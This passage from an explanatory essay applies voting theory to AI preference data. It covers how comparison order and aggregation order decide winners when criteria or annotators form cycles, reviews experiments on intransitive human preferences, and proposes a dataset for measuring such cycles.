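The theorems establish which chains exist but not which proposals people will make, so a chain that leads far from the annotators' ideals may be unlikely to occur. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) describe a division between authors who thought that "anything can happen" made a science of politics impossible and others who were less worried.

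One reply is that outcomes should fall in the uncovered set, which excludes (−1.5, 1.4). All three annotators prefer (0.2, 0.3) to that response, so (0.2, 0.3) also beats every response that (−1.5, 1.4) beats. The same argument excludes every response outside the triangle. Feld and colleagues show more generally that no option further than 4r from the centre of the yolk is in the uncovered set.

Strategic voting gives some reason to expect outcomes in this set. Feld and colleagues cite a result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast for agendas announced in advance. If voters know one another's preferences and look ahead, no agenda can end at an option covered by the starting point. Competition among proposers also tends to produce central outcomes.

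Another reply, which does not depend on foresight, is that each vote can move the outcome outward by at most 2r, because a point beats anything more than 2r further out. Ana, Ben and Cara can still reach (4.7, 5.5) in three votes. For the five annotators whose symmetry was broken by moving one ideal to (2.1, 1), r is only about 0.05, so getting from (2, 1) to the same response would take at least 52 votes. A slight asymmetry is therefore enough for the theorem to apply, but gives a proposer little power in practice. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of ideals, and probably to shrink as the number of voters grows.

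Limiting how much each proposal can change makes outward movement even harder. In an example by Feld and colleagues, r is 1 and each new proposal must be within 6 units of the current one. A vote can move the outcome outward by the full 2 units at a distance of 2 from the centre, but by at most about 0.6 at a distance of 10 and about 0.2 at 30. A developer who edits responses a little at a time faces this kind of limit.

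Experiments with committees support the expectation that outcomes will be central. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott asked groups of five to choose a point in a two-dimensional space, and paid each member more for points closer to an assigned ideal. One version had an unbeaten point. In another, the experimenters shifted one ideal slightly so that no point was unbeaten, and the groups' choices still clustered near the centre, with only slightly more spread. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008), in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, tested groups of five and of 35, and found that outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set. When they changed the members' preferences, the uncovered set moved and the outcomes moved with it.

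The reason for this is less clear. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, objected that the uncovered set is based on the assumption that voters are strategic and purely selfish. He varied how fair the available outcomes were while keeping the uncovered set in the same place, and his results strongly supported concern for others as an explanation.

Neither explanation fits preference data well. Annotators usually judge one pair at a time, without knowing what the other annotators want or which comparison comes next, so they have little opportunity to vote strategically or arrange a fair compromise. The limit of 2r per vote still applies if annotators' preferences are distance-like, but it is loosest when a few annotators have widely separated ideals, as Ana, Ben and Cara do.

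## How does the order of comparisons decide the winner?

The chains in McKelvey's theorem need someone to keep writing new responses that defeat the latest winner. With a fixed set of responses, whoever organises the comparisons can still influence the result by choosing the order of the comparisons.

An amendment agenda compares two options, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the next option, until one remains. The name comes from English-speaking legislatures, which vote on amendments to a bill in this way. A developer who keeps the best response so far and compares each new response with it is using an amendment agenda. In a knockout bracket, as in a tennis tournament, the organiser pairs off all the options, then the winners, and so on until one remains. Some procedures use this format to have AI judges pick the best of many responses.

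If there is a Condorcet winner, the order makes no difference under either procedure, because that option beats every opponent it meets. The order matters only when there is a cycle at the top.

### Three responses, three agendas

In the jet-lag example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two criteria to one. With only three responses, one must sit out the first round of a bracket, so the bracket is the same as an amendment agenda. There are three possible orders.

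| First comparison | Survivor | Last to enter | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The response that enters last always wins. Each response beats only one of the other two, and the winner of the first comparison has already beaten that one, so it loses to the last response. An organiser who wants B to win can therefore hold B back until the end, and every comparison will still reflect a real majority. An order chosen for convenience also decides the winner, even if nobody intends the result.

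The records of such a run look consistent. If C enters last, A beats B and then C beats A, which fits the ranking C, A, B. The comparison that would reveal the cycle, B against C, is never made. Miller points out that this is true of every amendment agenda. With m options, it uses only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible comparisons, or nine of 45 for ten responses, and each loser drops out after one defeat, so the results can never contain a cycle.

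### Which responses can an agenda select?

Suppose no two options tie and every voter is sincere, meaning they always support whichever of the two options they rank higher. Then an option can win under some amendment agenda if and only if it is in the top cycle. Miller outlines the proof.

An option outside the top cycle cannot win. A member of the cycle eventually enters the comparisons, and if the current survivor is an outsider, the member beats it, because every member beats every outsider. After that, only another member can defeat the survivor, so the final winner is a member too.

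The second half shows that every member of the top cycle can win. The members form a circle in which each beats the next, so the organiser can list them in that order, starting with the intended winner. The organiser can also list the options outside the top cycle so that each beats the next, by taking them one at a time and inserting each just ahead of the first option in the list that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. The last member of the top cycle beats all the outsiders, so the second list can follow the first. The organiser then brings in the options from the back of the combined list to the front. Each newcomer beats the survivor, so the intended winner, which enters last, wins.

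When ties are possible, an unbeaten option can still lose. Adding clarity as a fourth criterion in the jet-lag example left A unbeaten, with a win over B and a tie with C. But if A meets B first and the organiser breaks ties in favour of the newcomer, C wins.

The theorem has an unpleasant consequence for the earlier four-response example, in which D is in the top cycle although C is better than D on every criterion. The scores below match that example's rankings.

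| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Honesty | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Brevity | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The organiser can make D win by comparing B with C first, then the winner with A, and then the winner of that comparison with D. B beats C on helpfulness and honesty, A beats B on helpfulness and brevity, and D beats A on honesty and brevity. C is six points better than D on each of the three criteria, but the two are never compared because C is eliminated in the first comparison. From the records, the developer would conclude that D is the best of the four and C the worst.

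D wins under only one of the twelve possible amendment agendas, the one just described. B wins under five, and A and C under three each. Four responses have twelve agendas because the order of the first two makes no difference.

Entering late is an advantage because a late option has fewer opponents to beat. The last response to enter wins in nine of the twelve orders, and the third wins in the other three. Miller shows that when there is no Condorcet winner, the first two members of the top cycle to enter can never win, because one loses to the other and the survivor must eventually meet a member that beats it. He also notes that options outside the top cycle don't affect the outcome, wherever they enter. Adding a response can therefore change the winner only if it joins the top cycle.

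### Knockout brackets

A balanced bracket gives the organiser less freedom. The four responses can be paired in only three ways.

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C against D | A against C | C |
| A against C, B against D | C against B | B |
| A against D, B against C | D against B | B |

A and D can no longer win, because the winner of a four-way bracket must win two comparisons and each of these responses beats only one other. In an amendment agenda, the option that enters last needs only one win. In a balanced bracket of n options, the winner needs log₂ n wins, which is three for eight options and four for sixteen. An option that beats fewer others than that cannot win under any seeding (assignment of options to places in the bracket).

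A favourite that beats enough others may still have no suitable seeding, because the rivals that would beat it must lose to somebody else before they meet it. For an amendment agenda, the organiser only has to find the top cycle and put the options in order, which a computer can do quickly even for a long list. For brackets, Haris Aziz and colleagues proved in 2014 that deciding whether a favourite can be made to win is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast as the field gets larger.

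Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, found methods of seeding a bracket so that a favourite wins. They work well when the favourite beats only a few options or loses to only a few. The first case is simple, since a favourite that beats three others can win a bracket of at most eight. The second took much more work, including a proof that if fewer than log₂ n of the n options beat the favourite and it can win at all, then some winning seeding eliminates at least one of those rivals in every round until none remain.

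Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* that the problem is still hard when deleting a single comparison would remove the favourite from every cycle. It is also hard when there are no cycles among the rivals that beat the favourite and none among the options that it beats.

This difficulty protects large fields from a deliberate organiser, but not the small sets of responses in preference data. Eight responses have 315 different brackets, which a computer can check one by one. Sixteen have more than 638 million, but the best exact methods that Liu and colleagues cite take time roughly proportional to 2ⁿ for n responses, and 2¹⁶ is only 65,536.

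An organiser who deliberately chooses the order to pick the winner must also know the result of every possible comparison beforehand, and anyone who knows that could report the cycle instead. A more likely problem is a seeding that nobody thought about. If a developer drew the bracket for the four responses at random, B would win two times out of three and C the rest. When C won, the developer couldn't tell from the results that its win had depended on the draw.

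### Voters who look ahead

People who care about the final result may do better by not voting sincerely. Suppose the voters in the jet-lag example are three annotators who each care about only one criterion, and each wants the developer to end up using their favourite response. They know one another's rankings and that A will be compared with B first, then the winner with C.

Voters can work out how to vote by backward induction, starting from the last vote. That vote settles the result, so nobody gains by voting insincerely in it. If A has survived the first vote, C will win, and if B has survived, B will win. The first vote, between A and B, therefore decides whether C or B wins.

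The annotator who cares about helpfulness ranks the responses A, B, C. Voting for A would lead to C, this annotator's last choice, so they do better by voting for B. The annotator who cares about honesty ranks B first and also votes for it. B therefore wins this comparison and then beats C. The annotator who cares about brevity now gets the response they like least, but cannot prevent this because the other two are a majority.

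The same reasoning gives C as the winner when A enters last, and A when B enters last. Entering last is now a handicap instead of an advantage, and Miller shows that this holds for amendment agendas in general. He also shows that, when everyone looks ahead, only options in the uncovered set can win. In the four-response example this excludes D, which C covers. The organiser can still make any of the other three win: C by putting A last, A by putting B last, and B by putting either C or D last.

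Looking ahead does not always come naturally, even to professional legislators. Miller gives a simplified account of a vote in the US Congress in the 1950s on federal aid to schools. Representative Powell proposed an amendment to deny the aid to states with segregated schools. Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the original bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the original bill, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans wanted no bill, but preferred the amended bill to the original.

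These preferences form a cycle. The amendment passed, and the amended bill then lost the vote against having no bill. Northern Democrats could have secured the original bill by voting against the amendment, even though they agreed with it. Miller suggests that this might have angered their constituents, a risk that backward induction on the bill alone leaves out. He adds that some people might suspect the Republicans of having supported the amendment only to defeat the bill.

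Voters' foresight protects them less when the organiser can choose from more types of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* criticises earlier work for assuming amendment agendas, since many agendas in Congress are of other types. When all the types allowed by common parliamentary practice are included, the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even if voters are strategic.

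The organiser can also gain by choosing each proposal only after seeing the result of the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an organiser who does this and cannot commit to later proposals. The voters look ahead, yet the organiser gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result requires a rich set of options, such as positions in a space or ways of dividing a sum, so it fits a developer who generates new responses along the way better than one who has four finished responses.

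None of this applies when the voters are criteria, because a criterion has no preference about the final outcome and its verdict on a pair doesn't depend on later comparisons. If honesty is measured by counting false claims, for example, the counts for A and B are the same whatever comparison follows. The results for sincere voting therefore apply in full, including the one about dominated winners. Only the people who choose the criteria or the agenda can act strategically.

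Annotators could in principle vote strategically, but they seldom know what the others want or which comparison comes next. They are also paid to judge separate pairs by written guidelines, so they usually have no stake in which response finally wins.

### The flying club

All of this assumes that people vote as the models describe. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tested whether an agenda could control a group's decision in practice. They began with a large flying club they belonged to, which had to choose its fleet of aircraft. They report that earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about these, and the club was to choose one by majority vote at a single meeting.

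Plott (1986) recalls in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that only one member knew the agenda was designed to lead the club to that member's favourite fleet. The theory behind the agenda was untested and the other members' preferences were largely unknown, but the club still chose the intended fleet.

Each vote on the agenda was a choice between sets of fleets, rather than between two individual fleets. The jet-lag example shows why such votes are harder to predict. Suppose the first question is whether to take A or to choose between B and C later. If each of the three annotators votes for the side that contains their favourite response, the B-or-C side wins 2 to 1, and B then beats C. If each votes against the side that contains their least favourite, A wins 2 to 1. Both ways of voting are reasonable, and people may differ in which they use. Plott and Levine allowed for this in their theory by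 treating each individual's decision rule as random.

One successful meeting is weak evidence that the agenda decided the outcome, because the club might have chosen that fleet under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore set up laboratory committees, using what a questionnaire after the meeting had shown about some members' preferences. They gave participants preferences by paying them different amounts depending on which option the group chose, and told each person only their own amounts. These preferences were close to those in the questionnaire, with some changes that made it slightly harder for the agenda to produce the intended result. The committees had fewer options than the club, and the options were labelled with letters, with no mention of aircraft, so that feelings about aeroplanes could not affect the votes. The agenda was mathematically identical to the club's.

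The researchers then changed the agenda but kept the preferences fixed, and the groups' decisions changed. Plott considers this decisive evidence that the agenda influenced the outcome in the laboratory. Plott and Levine conclude that the club's own decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental".

That conclusion about the club is weaker than the laboratory result. Plott says it assumes that the club members' preferences were close to those in the laboratory, and that the members turned their preferences into votes as the laboratory participants did. More experiments can address the first assumption, and by 1986 he knew of no set of preferences for which the theory had failed. The second is a judgement about behaviour that evidence from the meeting cannot settle.

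Communication may also affect the outcome. *Communication and Agenda Influence*, a 1978 follow-up, cautions that the original experiments restricted conversation among committee members rather severely. Talking would let members learn what others want and agree on how to vote. Annotators who judge pairs separately are similarly restricted, but unlike the committee members, they don't gain or lose money depending on which option wins. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agendas affect groups of people than that any particular annotation procedure is vulnerable.

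### Criteria first or annotators first

When several annotators judge several criteria, the result can also depend on whether their votes are combined first across annotators or first across criteria. This can happen even with only two responses, and so only one possible comparison.

Suppose five annotators compare X with Y on helpfulness, honesty and tone, and each then prefers the response that is better on more criteria.

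| Annotator | Helpfulness | Honesty | Tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | X | X |
| 3 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Majority | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

X wins on all three criteria if the developer first combines the annotators' votes on each criterion, but Y wins if each annotator first combines the criteria. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, which Rae and Daudt named in 1976 after Moise Ostrogorski, a Russian political sociologist who criticized political parties. In the political version, the criteria are issues and the responses are party platforms, so the party with the more popular position on every issue loses the election.

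The three annotators who prefer Y do so for different reasons. Each is in the minority on two criteria, and the pair is different for each annotator. X has nine of the fifteen separate judgements, but six of those come from two annotators who would still have preferred X with only two each.

The paradox can occur only when the votes are fairly close. For Y to win overall, more than half the annotators must favour it on at least two of the three criteria, which gives Y more than a third of all the separate judgements. X therefore cannot lose in this way if it has at least two-thirds of them. With three criteria, the smallest number of annotators for which the paradox can occur is five, if all verdicts are strict and the criteria count equally. With four annotators, as in MultiPref, X would need at least three votes on each criterion, or nine in total, and Y would need three annotators to favour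 it on at least two criteria each, or six votes in total. That makes fifteen votes, but four annotators give only twelve judgements.

Unequal weights make the conflict easier to produce. Miller gives an example that needs only three voters and two issues, here recast as annotators judging helpfulness and honesty. The first annotator favours X on both criteria. The second favours X on helpfulness and Y on honesty, but cares more about honesty. The third favours Y on helpfulness and X on honesty, but cares more about helpfulness. X wins both criteria by 2 to 1, yet the second and third annotators prefer Y overall because each cares more about the criterion on which they were outvoted. This could also happen with four annotators in a dataset like MultiPref, where annotators give an overall preference without a formula.

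The connection with majority cycles appears when the developer can also produce mixtures of X and Y, such as a response with the honesty of X and the tone of Y. Three criteria with two versions each give eight possible responses. Each response can be written as three letters, so that XXX is the original X and XYY takes only its helpfulness from X. Of any two responses, each of the five annotators prefers the one that matches more of their own verdicts.

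XYY beats YYY by 3 to 2 because annotators 1, 2 and 3 prefer the X version of helpfulness. XXY, which also uses the X version of honesty, beats XYY by 3 to 2, and XXX, which uses the X version of tone as well, beats XXY by 3 to 2. But YYY beats XXX by 3 to 2, as the table shows, so the four responses form a cycle.

Any response that has the Y version of some criterion loses to the same response with the X version. The only response with no Y version is XXX, which loses to YYY. All eight responses are therefore beaten, so there is no Condorcet winner. Miller concludes more generally that if voters' preferences on one issue do not depend on how the others turn out, only the combination of majority-supported options can be a Condorcet winner. When that combination loses, as in the Ostrogorski paradox, a cycle must exist. If the dataset contains only X and Y, the cycle cannot be observed directly,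 but the disagreement between the two orders of combining is a sign of it.

In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the name more broadly, for any case in which the combination chosen issue by issue is not a Condorcet winner. A developer can check all eight mixtures of three criteria by hand, but twenty criteria give more than a million. Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether any Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard even without weights, so no efficient general method is known.

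The same chain of changes connects XXX, the combination chosen criterion by criterion, to every other mixture through a series of majority wins. This places XXX in the top cycle, so some amendment agenda would still select it. *Condorcet choice and the Ostrogorski paradox* proves that, with other patterns of votes, the combination chosen this way may even lie outside the uncovered set.

When a dataset records one overall label per annotator, each annotator has already combined the criteria, and a majority vote over the labels gives Y. When a dataset has separate labels for each criterion, the developer can choose the order. A developer who first combines the annotators' votes on each criterion and then counts the criteria each response wins gets X.

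Instructions to annotators can also change the result. If all five put helpfulness first, roughly in line with NVIDIA's guidelines, annotator 3 would prefer X overall and X would win by either route.

Neither order is right for every kind of disagreement. If the annotators disagree about a fact, such as whether a response contains a false claim, there is a good case for combining their verdicts on that criterion first, so that individual errors can cancel out before anyone weighs honesty against tone. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the overall labels show that three of the five people would rather receive Y, which the separate criteria do not show. The conflict also depends on taking a majority at each stage, which discards the margin of each vote. Adding up all fifteen judgements with equal weight gives X a lead of 9 to 6, whether the developer adds by row or by column.

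## How often do people's judgements form cycles?

The examples of cycles so far used rankings chosen to produce them. Most of the evidence on how often real people's judgements form cycles comes from psychologists and economists, who have tested since the 1950s whether one person's choices are transitive when the options differ on several attributes.

### Marriage partners, gambles and college applicants

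One of the earliest experiments has the same structure as the jet-lag example. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three criteria ranked the partners as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
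| Wealth | z | x | y |

Seventeen students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this to the students picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi repeats the argument with universities compared on research, teaching and outside impact, and considers such a cyclic preference quite reasonable.

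May designed the partners so that the criteria would form a cycle, and 27% of the students gave answers that followed it. The figure therefore does not measure how often cycles arise in ordinary choices. It is also uncertain, because each student judged each pair once and could not express indifference. A student who guessed on the last pair could have given the same answers as one who firmly held all three preferences.

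Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, controlled for guessing by repeating the choices. His first experiment used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1/24. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. After a short test with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in this order but the better chance when they were at opposite ends. These eight chose between each of the ten possible pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions.

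Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five by his test. One participant chose the gamble with the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time in every neighbouring pair, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

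In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again kept only the students who showed the expected pattern in a first session, 15 of 36. He then gave each of them five applicants, spaced to suit that student's earlier choices, and showed each pair three times. Going by the majority of the three answers to each pair, 30.7% of triples of applicants were cyclic, compared with 19.9% expected if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive. None of the students had noticed any cycles, and one who saw the record of his own said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

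These rates do not apply to people in general, because Tversky selected the participants and designed the options to find out whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. When he gave the short test to 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight did when he reduced the steps in prize money to 10 cents.

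Following a majority of criteria cannot explain Tversky's cycles either. The gambles have two attributes, and two criteria can never produce a majority cycle. The applicants have three, but emotional stability and social skill ranked them identically, so a majority of criteria would always have matched that ranking. Tversky attributed the cycles to people ignoring small differences on one attribute, a rule discussed in a later section. Of the two researchers, only May tested whether people form cycles by following a majority of criteria.

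### Changing preferences or cyclic preferences?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even repeated choices like Tversky's do not establish cyclic preferences. In their example, an academic always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, yet over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. An annotator who thinks mainly of helpfulness on some days, honesty on others and brevity on the rest would show the same pattern when comparing the jet-lag responses. Tversky defines preference by the majority of choices across occasions, and such majorities can cycle as majorities across people can.

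Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If someone has a consistent ranking on every occasion, however often it changes, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a mixture of rankings can't produce proportions that add up to more than 2. The same reasoning limits the size of majorities in a cycle. The academic is exactly at the limit, because three times two-thirds is 2. If someone chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, the proportions would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings could explain.

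The total for Tversky's participant with the 15% figure also exceeds the limit. For the gambles worth $5.00, $4.25 and $4.00, the three proportions are 45%, 85% and 85%, which add up to 2.15. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of this total is about 0.16, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found no significant violation of the limit in Tversky's data.

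In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's original analysis used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his violations of transitivity was significant under the right one. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not allow for the possibility that people's rankings change.

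They then applied their test to 107 data sets in which many people had each faced the same choices, including May's. Twelve exceeded the limits, four of them significantly. At the 5% level, we would expect about five significant results by chance alone.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cyclic preferences is weak but shows that this test can miss them. Suppose somebody judges three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choice on every pair. Their choices form a cycle in every round, but the proportions choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 1.98, which is under the limit of 2, so the test does not detect the cycles.

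This weakens the reanalysis of May's data in particular, because the test uses only the proportion of students who chose each partner in each pair. It doesn't account for the same 17 students having given all three cyclic answers.

Birnbaum also questions the assumption that repeated choices are independent. In an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 18 people judged the same gambles 20 times. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 people, choices tended to match less between rounds that were further apart. Their preferences seem to have drifted during the study rather than being drawn afresh for each choice.

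His alternative is to ask each question twice in the same round. If a person has a fixed preference and answers wrongly with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often people reverse their answers. In 2007, Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez used this method with 327 people and gambles like Tversky's, with prizes a hundred times larger. They estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences on the three gambles they analysed.

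One participant in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues showed the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of the 20 rounds, and Birnbaum says this cycle may or may not be real. He suspects that some of Tversky's original cycles were real, although later researchers have had difficulty reproducing them.

Both sides therefore agree that real cycles are rare in choices between gambles. This gives a developer only limited reassurance, because these gambles have just two criteria, the prize and the chance of winning it. Choosing the option that is better on more criteria cannot cause a cycle when there are only two, so the 1% figure may be too low for responses that differ on three or more.

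### How many cycles can noise produce?

A developer who finds a cycle in one annotator's labels needs to know how many to expect from mistakes. Suppose the annotator really ranks the responses A, B, C and gives the wrong label for any pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. The labels form a cycle in two cases:

- Only the label for A against C is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)².
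- The labels for A against B and B against C are both wrong and the third is right, which has probability e²(1 − e).

The probabilities of the possible false cycles add up to e(1 − e). The chance that an annotator gives different answers when asked twice about the same pair is 2e(1 − e). Under these assumptions, the expected share of false cycles is therefore half the rate at which annotators reverse their own judgements.

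*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a reversal rate for AI responses. Participants compared two responses to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), so the reversal rate was 32%. This implies that e is 0.2 and that 16% of triples would appear cyclic even if nobody had cyclic preferences. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

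| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Implied error rate | Expected false cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% | 21% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% | 13% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% | 16% |

The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences because these were more consistent. This reduces noise, but it may also remove the pairs in which the criteria conflict most evenly, where a real cycle would be most likely.

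The 16% is a rough figure. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 21%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The calculation also treats every disagreement as a mistake, which would make the error rate too high, since some participants may have changed their minds in three days or moved to "about the same", which the scale allowed. Participants who remembered their first answers would make it too low. The researchers had also picked pairs with large differences between the responses, so ordinary pairs could be harder to judge consistently.

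Equal error rates are the least realistic assumption. If A is much better than C and B is in between, people should make fewer mistakes about A and C than about the other two pairs. Birnbaum's estimates for the 327 people follow this pattern, with error rates of 11% to 13% for neighbouring gambles and 4% to 10% for the rest. An annotator with an error rate of 25% for the two neighbouring pairs and 10% for A against C would agree with themselves 69% of the time, almost the same as in the memory study, but only 11% of triples would appear cyclic.

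Cycles can also be more frequent when annotators make more errors on some pairs than on others. An annotator who is certain that A is better than B and B is better than C, but guesses between A and C, will produce a cycle half the time. One who sees no difference between the three responses but has to choose anyway will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise forced-choice experiments for this kind of reason. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference scale also had no middle option.

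The same arithmetic applies to May's result. If every student had a consistent ranking and the same error rate on all three pairs, each would have at most a 4/27 chance of showing the particular cycle he found, so at most about 9 of the 62 would be expected to show it. He found 17, too many for this kind of noise to explain. But if many students were sure about two of the pairs and undecided between z and x, guessing could account for all 17.

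Repeating all the comparisons can distinguish between the two explanations. With an error rate of 0.2, someone with a consistent ranking would show the same cycle twice in a row less than 2% of the time. Someone with a real cyclic preference would show it twice about 26% of the time. In an experiment published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes, two at a time, and repeat the task two months later. More than 90% of the cycles in the first round did not return. The rest involved crimes the students had ranked very close together, so Rose attributed them to guessing as well.

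Combining annotators' judgements also reduces noise. If five annotators share the same true ranking and each independently errs on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on about 6% of pairs, and false cycles fall from 16% to about 5% of triples. Real cycles across criteria would become clearer, because annotators who follow the majority of criteria all make the same choices.

### Why most preference data cannot show a cycle

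AI preference data can contain cycles in the majority preference across criteria or in an annotator's own overall preferences. Detecting the first kind requires someone to judge at least three responses to the same prompt on each criterion. For the second, the annotator must also compare the same responses overall, in separate pairs. If they instead rank all the responses at once or give each a single overall score, their overall judgements cannot form a cycle.

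Most collections cannot show whether combining criteria produces cycles, because they have only two responses per prompt. HelpSteer2-Preference has this limit, even though its annotators rated both responses on five criteria. So does Preference-Dissection, a set of human-labelled pairs that *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses in its experiments. Other collections have more responses per prompt but keep only an overall label.

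Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models introduced in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the data needed to detect cycles because it records preferences by criterion, but each item compares only two responses. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt, and three people labelled which response was better on a given criterion, with ties allowed. The benchmark has 3,725 labelled pairs covering text, images, video and audio. During quality control, Jin and colleagues discarded 15% of the items because the annotators' preferences conflicted. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs a right answer, but it also removes disagreements that could form cycles between annotators.

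UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, each rated separately on four criteria. Four criteria can produce a cycle of four responses, or of three if some ratings tie, so a researcher could count the cycles in this dataset. However, as Lee and colleagues note, the ratings come from GPT-4, not from people. The count would therefore describe GPT-4's ratings rather than people's judgements.

| Dataset | Judge | Separate criteria | Responses compared |
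|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | Five | Two per prompt |
| MultiPref | People | Three | About two pairs per prompt on average |
| Omni-RewardBench | People | Written for each prompt | Two per item |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four | Four per prompt |

MultiPref is the best existing dataset for measuring how often cycles occur. It averages two pairs of responses per prompt, so some prompts may have all three pairs among three responses. Anyone with the data could group the pairs by prompt, keep the complete triples and count the cycles, both across the three criteria and in the overall labels. However, if different annotators judged each pair in a triple, the overall labels could not show whether any one person's preferences form a cycle.

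No published study appears to have measured how often majorities of criteria form cycles in human annotations of AI responses. Researchers have measured cycles among AI judges and benchmark metrics, and have built datasets with deliberate cycles, but neither gives a rate for people. The 5.6% rate for three random criteria can't be used as an estimate for people because real criteria are related.

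### A dataset that would supply the missing rate

The simplest suitable dataset would have three responses to each prompt, with the same annotators comparing all three pairs. For each pair, an annotator would say which response is better on helpfulness, on honesty, on brevity and overall, with ties allowed. The pairs would appear separately, mixed with other prompts, so that annotators could not easily adjust one answer to fit another. The published data would include every individual label.

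This would be feasible by current standards. If the true rate is about 5%, a random sample of 500 prompts would measure it to within about two percentage points, ignoring labelling errors. If five annotators per prompt each gave four verdicts on each of three pairs, and did everything twice, the study would collect 60,000 verdicts, compared with about 167,000 in MultiPref.

The second round is needed to estimate the noise, and more rounds would allow conclusions about individuals. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had each participant make every choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, which is enough to estimate a separate error rate for every person and every choice. The experiment used gambles designed to produce cycles in people who pick whichever option is more likely to give the better result, a rule that resembles counting the criteria that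 favour each option. Few annotators would read the same long responses 60 times, so a study of AI responses would need fewer rounds and more people.

A random sample of prompts would show how often the criteria form a cycle. But if they did so for 5% of prompts, a sample of 500 would contain only about 25 cycles, too few to learn much about how annotators react to them. A second set of prompts could follow May's design, with responses written so that the criteria form a cycle. The share of annotators whose overall choices repeatedly follow that cycle would show how common it is to choose the response that wins on most criteria.

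The layout of the task could affect how often judgements form cycles. Tversky argued that people are more likely to give each option an overall value when they see the options one after another, and to compare attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one after another. Cycles can arise from comparing by attribute but not from overall values. MultiPref's annotators judged each pair on separate criteria as well as overall, which may encourage comparison by attribute. A study could test this by asking half the annotators for only an overall preference and asking the other half to judge the criteria first.

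## What does a reward model do with a cycle?

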